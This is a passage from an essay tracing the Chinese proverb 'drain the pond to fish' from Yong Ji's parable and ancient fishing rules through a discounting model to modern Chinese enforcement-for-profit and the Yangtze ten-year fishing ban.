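In the short run the chief minister was right. Chu insisted on going first in the oath, and Jin gave way. Five years later the same states met at Guo to renew the covenant, and a Jin officer warned Zhao Wu, who headed Jin's government, that Chu would humiliate him again. The new Chu chief minister, Prince Wei, was notorious among the lords for bad faith. In the Chinese Text Project's *Zuo Zhuan Commentary on the Spring and Autumn Annals (Lower)*, Zhao Wu replies that he will take good faith as his root, like a farmer who keeps weeding and banking up the soil, and who may face a famine but will certainly have a good year. His reply closely resembles Yong Ji's argument.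 According to the Chinese Text Project's *Zhao Gong*, Jin then agreed to Chu's request that they simply read the old text over the sacrifice, which spared Chu a new contest over who went first.

Prince Wei seized the throne of Chu that same year. The Han Feizi tells his story in the same chapter as the jade and the horses. As king, he called the lords together, arrested the heir of Song for arriving late, and insulted the lord of Xu. An attendant warned him that earlier kings had lost their followers this way. His ministers turned on him during a journey south, and he starved to death. The story's moral is that rudeness to other lords leads to ruin, so the Han Feizi does take account of onlookers elsewhere.

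The good year that Zhao Wu predicted is harder to find. Jin and Chu fought no more major battles against each other, which was a real gain. But Chu annexed the small states of Chen and Cai in the 530s, and Jin did not stop it. The two states regained their independence only after the king of Chu died.

Small states also cared whether an ally was strong enough to protect them. Zheng lay between Jin and Chu and changed sides repeatedly. In 564 BCE, when Jin tried to make it swear obedience to Jin alone, a Zheng minister added to the oath that Zheng would follow whichever state had the propriety *and the strength* to shelter its people. Chu attacked within months, and Zheng went over to Chu. The following year the Jin minister Zhi Ying abandoned a siege of Zheng. A scholar's introduction reproduced in *China 560s BC*, a set of podcast notes, has him conceding that Jin "can neither stop Chu nor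 protect Zheng". A reputation for keeping promises would not have helped Jin much there, because Zheng needed an ally that could win.

The last group of onlookers was inside Jin, and Yi Shang treats them as the greatest danger. Jin did fall to its own ministers, not to Chu. The Han Feizi says that Jin perished without losing its land or its walls, because six ministerial families took control of it. (Han Fei's ancestors were one of the six.) But nothing connects the ministers' ambitions with a prize-giving nearly two centuries earlier, and the Han Feizi blames rulers for losing control of their ministers, not for setting a bad example.

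### Counting the fish

A little arithmetic shows where the two sides part. Suppose a pond yields 100 fish if its owner drains it, or 20 a year for ever, starting now. Let p be the chance, each year, that he still holds the pond the year after. On average, restraint brings him

20 + 20p + 20p² + … = 20/(1 − p) fish.

If p is 0.9, that comes to 200 fish, and he should not drain the pond. If p is 0.5, it comes to 40, and he should drain it. The two plans yield the same number of fish on average when p is 0.8, which gives him an average of five harvests before he loses the pond.

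Impatience has the same effect as danger. An owner who is certain to keep the pond but discounts the future at 25% a year values a fish next year at 1/1.25, or 0.8, of a fish today. His calculation gives the same result, so he is also indifferent.

The mathematician Colin Clark worked out a more realistic case in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973), where the stock grows and catching it costs money. He showed that even an owner with no competitors can make the most profit by wiping the stock out. This happens when the discount rate is high enough compared with the rate at which the animals breed, and when even the last of them sell for more than they cost to catch. The owner then earns more by selling all the fish and investing the money elsewhere than by leaving some to breed. Yong Ji assumes that nobody who thought about next year would drain the pond, but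 Clark's owner can take future years into account and still profit most by draining it.

So far we have assumed that p is the same whatever the owner does. The critic argues that this was not true at Chengpu. Suppose a neighbour will try to seize the pond, and the owner can hold him off only by draining it and spending the fish on guards. Restraint now lowers p. If it cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5, the value of the same 20 fish a year falls from 200 to 40. On the critic's view, war favours draining the pond even more than this example does, because a state that wins keeps its future as well as what it gained.

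Yong Ji can reply that deceit also damages the future, by reducing trust. Suppose deceit gives Jin an 80% chance of winning, an open fight gives it 40%, and a defeated state is worth nothing, as the critic assumes. Deceit is then the better bet unless the loss of trust more than halves the victorious state's value, which would be a large loss from a trick with brushwood. But if a defeated state keeps half its value, as Jin's and Chu's recoveries suggest it might, honesty is the better choice once the loss of trust removes more than a quarter of the victor's value. These figures are invented, and nobody in 632 BCE could have known the real ones. They still show how much the critic's case depends on his claim that defeat is the end, which is its weakest part.

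These calculations leave out several things. They compare only two choices, but most owners could take 30 or 40 fish and see what happens. They use averages, which are of little help to a ruler who could lose his only state. They also assume that all the fish belong to the owner. At a discount rate of 25%, a fish twenty years from now counts for about a hundredth of a fish today. An owner may value his own future meals that way, but in twenty years other people may be living off the pond, and they will need the fish as much as he does now.

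## From hunting rules to a proverb about policy

Yong Ji used the pond to warn against deceit, but people today mostly use it to warn against overfishing, heavy taxes and wasted resources. In a way this returns the image to its origins, since early Chinese writers describe rules about when people could fish and hunt, some of them in the same book as the parable.

### Closed seasons

In the Almanacs, under the second month of spring, Lü Buwei's compilers forbid people to exhaust the rivers and marshes, drain the ponds or burn the forests. The first rule uses the same verb and noun as Yong Ji's remark.

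For the compilers, draining a marsh in the middle of spring would be wrong because it goes against the season, whatever happens to the fish. They don't mention next year's catch. Spring is when things are born and grow, and the government has to act accordingly. Officials protect seedlings, care for orphans, take the fetters off prisoners and halt lawsuits. If the ruler gives autumn's orders at that time, the compilers expect floods, cold weather and invading armies.

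A story in the Guoyu gives a more practical reason. One summer Duke Xuan of Lu, who ruled from 608 to 591 BCE, set his nets in the deep water of the Si river. An officer named Li Ge cut them up, threw them away and told him how people used to fish and hunt. When the great cold had passed, the warden of the waters took large fish for the ancestral temple, and then everyone could fish. While birds and beasts were carrying young, the wardens banned snares, and people speared fish and turtles for the summer. When the fish were breeding, the wardens banned small nets, and people trapped game in pits. So there was always something to catch. He said people should also spare fry, fawns, eggs and even insect larvae. The duke, he said, was netting fish while they were breeding, and this was greed without limit.

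The duke took this well. He called it a fine net, because it had taught him the right way, and told his officials to keep it as a reminder. A music master remarked that it would be better to keep Li Ge at his side. Li Ge is a much braver adviser than Yong Ji. (He also once rewrote an order in which the duke gave land to a foreign prince who had murdered his own ruler. He admitted that he deserved to die for it, and the duke let him go.)

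The philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, made fishing rules part of a programme of government. In passage 1A3 of the book named after him, King Hui of Liang complains that his population isn't growing, although he takes more trouble over his people than neighbouring rulers do. Mencius tells him that if people keep fine nets out of the ponds, there will be more fish and turtles than they can eat. Fine nets catch fish too young to breed, which coarser nets would let escape.

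Li Ge and Mencius both want people to go on fishing, within limits, an option that Yong Ji never mentions.

### From ponds to taxes

The link between fishing and taxation is easy to see in the Huainanzi. In "Zhushu", the chapter on the arts of rulership, Liu An's scholars first explain how to tax. A ruler must estimate the harvest and measure what the people have stored before he takes anything for himself. One man with a plough can work at most ten *mu* of land, and an average field yields at most four *dan* of grain per *mu*, so he harvests at most 40 *dan*. That has to feed his whole family, and in a year of drought or flood he has nothing left for taxes. The scholars want a state to save one year's food out of every three, and call a state with less than three years' food in store destitute.

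They go on to condemn greedy rulers who "fish" their people (侵漁) to satisfy endless desires. The next passage gives the laws of the former kings, which forbid draining marshes to fish and burning woods to hunt. Nobody may put a net in the water until the otter has "sacrificed" its fish. (Otters leave their catch on the bank, and people took this for an offering.) Nobody may take a fish less than a foot long (about 23 centimetres at the time) or eat a pig less than a year old. The scholars have just used the word "fish" for what a bad ruler does to his subjects, but they don't spell out the comparison between taxpayers and fish.

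In another chapter, "Benjing", the burned forest and the drained marsh are signs of an age in decline. The Wenzi, a Daoist book that shares much of its text with the Huainanzi, has a similar list, which Taiwan's Ministry of Education quotes in its dictionary of idioms. In it, the rulers of a declining age cut open pregnant animals and smash eggs, and the phoenix stops flying. They also dig wells, build city walls and keep livestock, so the complaint is about interfering with nature in general, and running out of fish is only a small part of it.

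### The four-character idiom

In *jié zé ér yú*, *jié* means to use up or dry up, *zé* is a marsh or pool, *ér* joins the two actions, and *yú* is the verb "to fish". Yong Ji's speech already contains this exact phrase, followed by his warning about next year. "Zhushu" has 涸 (*hé*, to dry up) as the first character instead, and dictionaries still list that version as a variant.

Once the phrase was familiar, writers could leave out the rest of the sentence, though some kept it. The ministry's entry on the burned forest quotes an essay on the Tang minister Li Xun by the Song dynasty writer Qin Guan, who says that burning the woods leaves no beasts the next year and draining the marsh leaves no fish. *竭泽而渔 (竭澤而漁) jié zé ér yú*, an online glossary entry, also cites the idiom in the official histories of the Three Kingdoms, the Song and the Ming. One of the Ming examples is in the treatise on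 punishments and law. None of the idiom's four characters refers to deceit or trust, so people could easily apply it to other subjects.

The online dictionary Handian defines the proverb in two ways, as short-sightedness or a lack of careful planning, and as squeezing people for all they have. These faults differ because short-sighted people mainly hurt themselves, while those who squeeze others may profit from it. *竭泽而渔 Drain the pond to fish*, a lesson for learners, has a model sentence that fits both definitions: levying heavy taxes on everyone is draining the pond to fish.

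The usual English equivalent is killing the goose that lays the golden eggs. Chinese also has "killing the hen to get the eggs" (殺雞取卵), which the Ministry of Education traces to Aesop. In the fable, a cottager and his wife own a hen that lays a golden egg every day. They kill her to get the lump of gold they think must be inside her, and find that she is like any other hen. The ministry's examples include a boss who keeps lengthening his employees' hours, and fish farmers who pump out too much groundwater to enlarge their ponds.

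Aesop's couple get nothing by killing their hen, because they were wrong about what was inside her, but Yong Ji admits that the man who drains his pond gets his fish. That makes the pond a better image for most real decisions, since people who use up a resource usually do gain something at first. The pond also allows for moderation, which the hen does not, because the man could catch some of the fish and leave the rest.

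Whether the warning fits a case depends on whether the stock grows back, whether the people who hold off will get the later catch, and whether they can get by until then.

### Fines and other people's ponds

In recent years Chinese officials have been trying to stop local agencies from raising money through fines and seizures. In this case the pond is private business, and the agencies need the warning.

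Zhao Hong (2026), a law professor at Peking University, describes an extreme case in *河南泌阳独创的“虹吸式执法”，比“远洋捕捞”更恶劣*. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 21 trucks carrying frozen meat ended up at a motorway exit in Biyang, a county in Henan province, although many had no reason to go near it. One was taking pigs' trotters worth 200,000 yuan from Guangxi to neighbouring Guangdong, but drove more than a thousand *li* (500 kilometres) north.

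According to Zhao, a middleman would offer a very low freight price online. Once the driver had loaded the meat, he changed his route and sent his position to the county's officers, who waited for him at the toll station. They seized the truck because its quarantine papers were incomplete. If the owner produced the right papers, they found other reasons to delay. The cold-storage bill soon exceeded the value of the meat, so owners gave up. The officers then sold the meat cheaply at a private auction, mostly to buyers with connections.

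Internet users called this "siphon enforcement". An older term, "distant-water fishing" (远洋捕捞), describes officers who travel to other provinces to seize firms' property. Zhao warns that enforcement for profit damages private business and destroys the public's trust in government agencies, a warning close to Yong Ji's original point.

The proverb assumes that the man who drains the pond will go hungry next year, but Biyang's officers were taking fish from other people's ponds. If a meat trader in Guangxi goes bankrupt, Guangxi loses the taxes and the jobs, and Biyang loses almost nothing. Telling the county to think of the future would not help much, because most of the later losses would fall on other places. Even when the businesses are local, an official who expects to change posts in a few years may not be there for the later catch, and officials in a county short of money may feel they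 can't wait.

So the pressure has to come from someone with an interest in all the ponds. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, has spent two years on a special campaign against profit-driven and unlawful cross-regional enforcement. Lin Lili (2026) explained the market regulator's new penalty rules in *企业最怕的不是罚，而是罚得没准头？*, a November commentary for People's Daily Online. The rules set national standards, and a firm isn't fined for a first offence if the harm was minor and the firm put things right promptly. Lin thinks firms fear unpredictable fines more than fines as such, and wants to stop agencies from fining to raise revenue. This also fits the parable, because a firm that can't predict what it will lose has less reason to invest, which leaves less to tax.

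Qin Xin'an (2026), an editor at the business news outlet Yicai, points out in *既治“小过重罚”，也治“重过小罚”* that some local governments go easy on big polluters to protect tax revenue and jobs. This leniency spares the firms but harms the rivers and the soil.

### The pond and the tree

Xi Jinping used the proverb on 17 January 2022, in a video speech to the World Economic Forum. He said that growing the economy by depleting resources and damaging the environment is like draining a pond to get fish, and that sacrificing growth to protect the environment is like climbing a tree to catch fish. He also said that China would phase down traditional energy gradually while it found reliable substitutes.

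The tree comes from Mencius (1A7), where Mencius tells King Xuan of Qi, who hopes to rule all the states by force, that he might as well climb a tree to look for fish. Mencius adds that the king's plan is worse, because a man who climbs a tree gets no fish but suffers no disaster afterwards. Xi's pairing makes climbing the tree look as bad as draining the pond, which is convenient for a government that wants to move slowly. If draining the pond does permanent damage and climbing the tree only reduces growth somewhat, a careful ruler should worry more about draining the pond.

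That depends on the resource. Fish, forests and groundwater can recover if people use them slowly enough, but coal does not re-form on any timescale that matters to a government. The main reason to leave coal in the ground is the climate, and a country that burns less shares the benefit with every other country, including those that burn more. Poor countries also find it harder to wait, because their people need electricity now. Xi's two images rule out the extremes, but they don't show how fast to cut emissions.

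### Ten years without nets

The ban on fishing in the Yangtze applies the proverb almost literally. On 1 January 2021 China stopped commercial fishing for ten years in the main river, its largest tributaries and the two large lakes connected to it, Poyang and Dongting. In *陕西通报2026年度长江十年禁渔成效*, Wang Yuhan (王, 2026) quotes a Shaanxi official who stresses that the ban applies to commercial fishing in natural waters and that fish farming can continue. This makes it much easier for China to wait, since most of its fish comes from farms.

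The fish seem to be coming back. Between 2021 and 2025, monitoring teams recorded 351 native species in the river basin, 43 more than before the ban, according to People's Daily Online's *Fish populations rebound in Yangtze River under 10-year fishing ban* (2026). In the main river, the amount of fish per unit of monitoring in 2025 was twice what it was before the ban. Wang reports that the number of species in Shaanxi's part of the basin has risen from 80 to 132. Sichuan Daily's *四川“一江五河”水生生物资源量上升* (2026) reports that aquatic life per unit in Sichuan's main rivers rose 19.66% in 2025.

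The doubling is better evidence than the species counts, because surveyors who look harder will find more species even if nothing has changed. The figures come from official monitoring. The ban is also not the only thing that has helped. Xinhua's *Yangtze River governance shows progress, offers insights for regional cooperation* (2026) reports that the share of monitored river sections in the wider region with good water rose from 67% in 2015 to 96.5%. Xinhua also admits that restoring the river to health will take substantially longer.

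Some of the stock can't renew itself without help. On the heavily dammed upper Yangtze, power companies breed and release fish. Xinhua's *China steps up fish restoration in hydropower-rich upper Yangtze* (2026) reports that more than 30 million were released into one tributary, the Yalong, over 16 years. China Three Gorges Corporation, which runs the largest dams, has released more than 3 million Yangtze sturgeon since 2011. Unmarked hatchery fish are hard to tell from wild ones, so another company has begun to mark all the young fish it releases, more than 680,000 this year, to help researchers find out how many survive.

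Shaanxi's rare cold-water fish face broken-up habitat, tiny wild populations and the risk of invasive species, and a ban on nets solves none of these problems. The ban came too late for the Chinese paddlefish, which could grow several metres long. The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it extinct in 2022.

The ban hurt fishers most directly. By the official count, about 231,000 had to stop fishing and gave up 111,000 boats. The government offered compensation, retraining and help with pensions, and China Daily's *China's fishing ban experience commended* (2026) reports that experts at a United Nations event praised this support. Few fishers could have lived on their savings for ten years without fishing. A fisher who stopped alone would also have left more fish for everyone else, so the ban has to cover everybody.

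It also has to be enforced, because poaching pays better as the fish recover. In the first nine months of 2026, Shaanxi's officers removed more than 380 illegal nets and handled 124 cases of illegal fishing. Fishing crimes there fell by 23% in the first eight months compared with a year earlier.

The ban runs until the end of 2030. Fishers who gave up their boats and licences have no guarantee of getting them back. A man who was 55 when the ban began will be 65 when it ends, so if fishing resumes, other people will probably catch the fish he had to leave.
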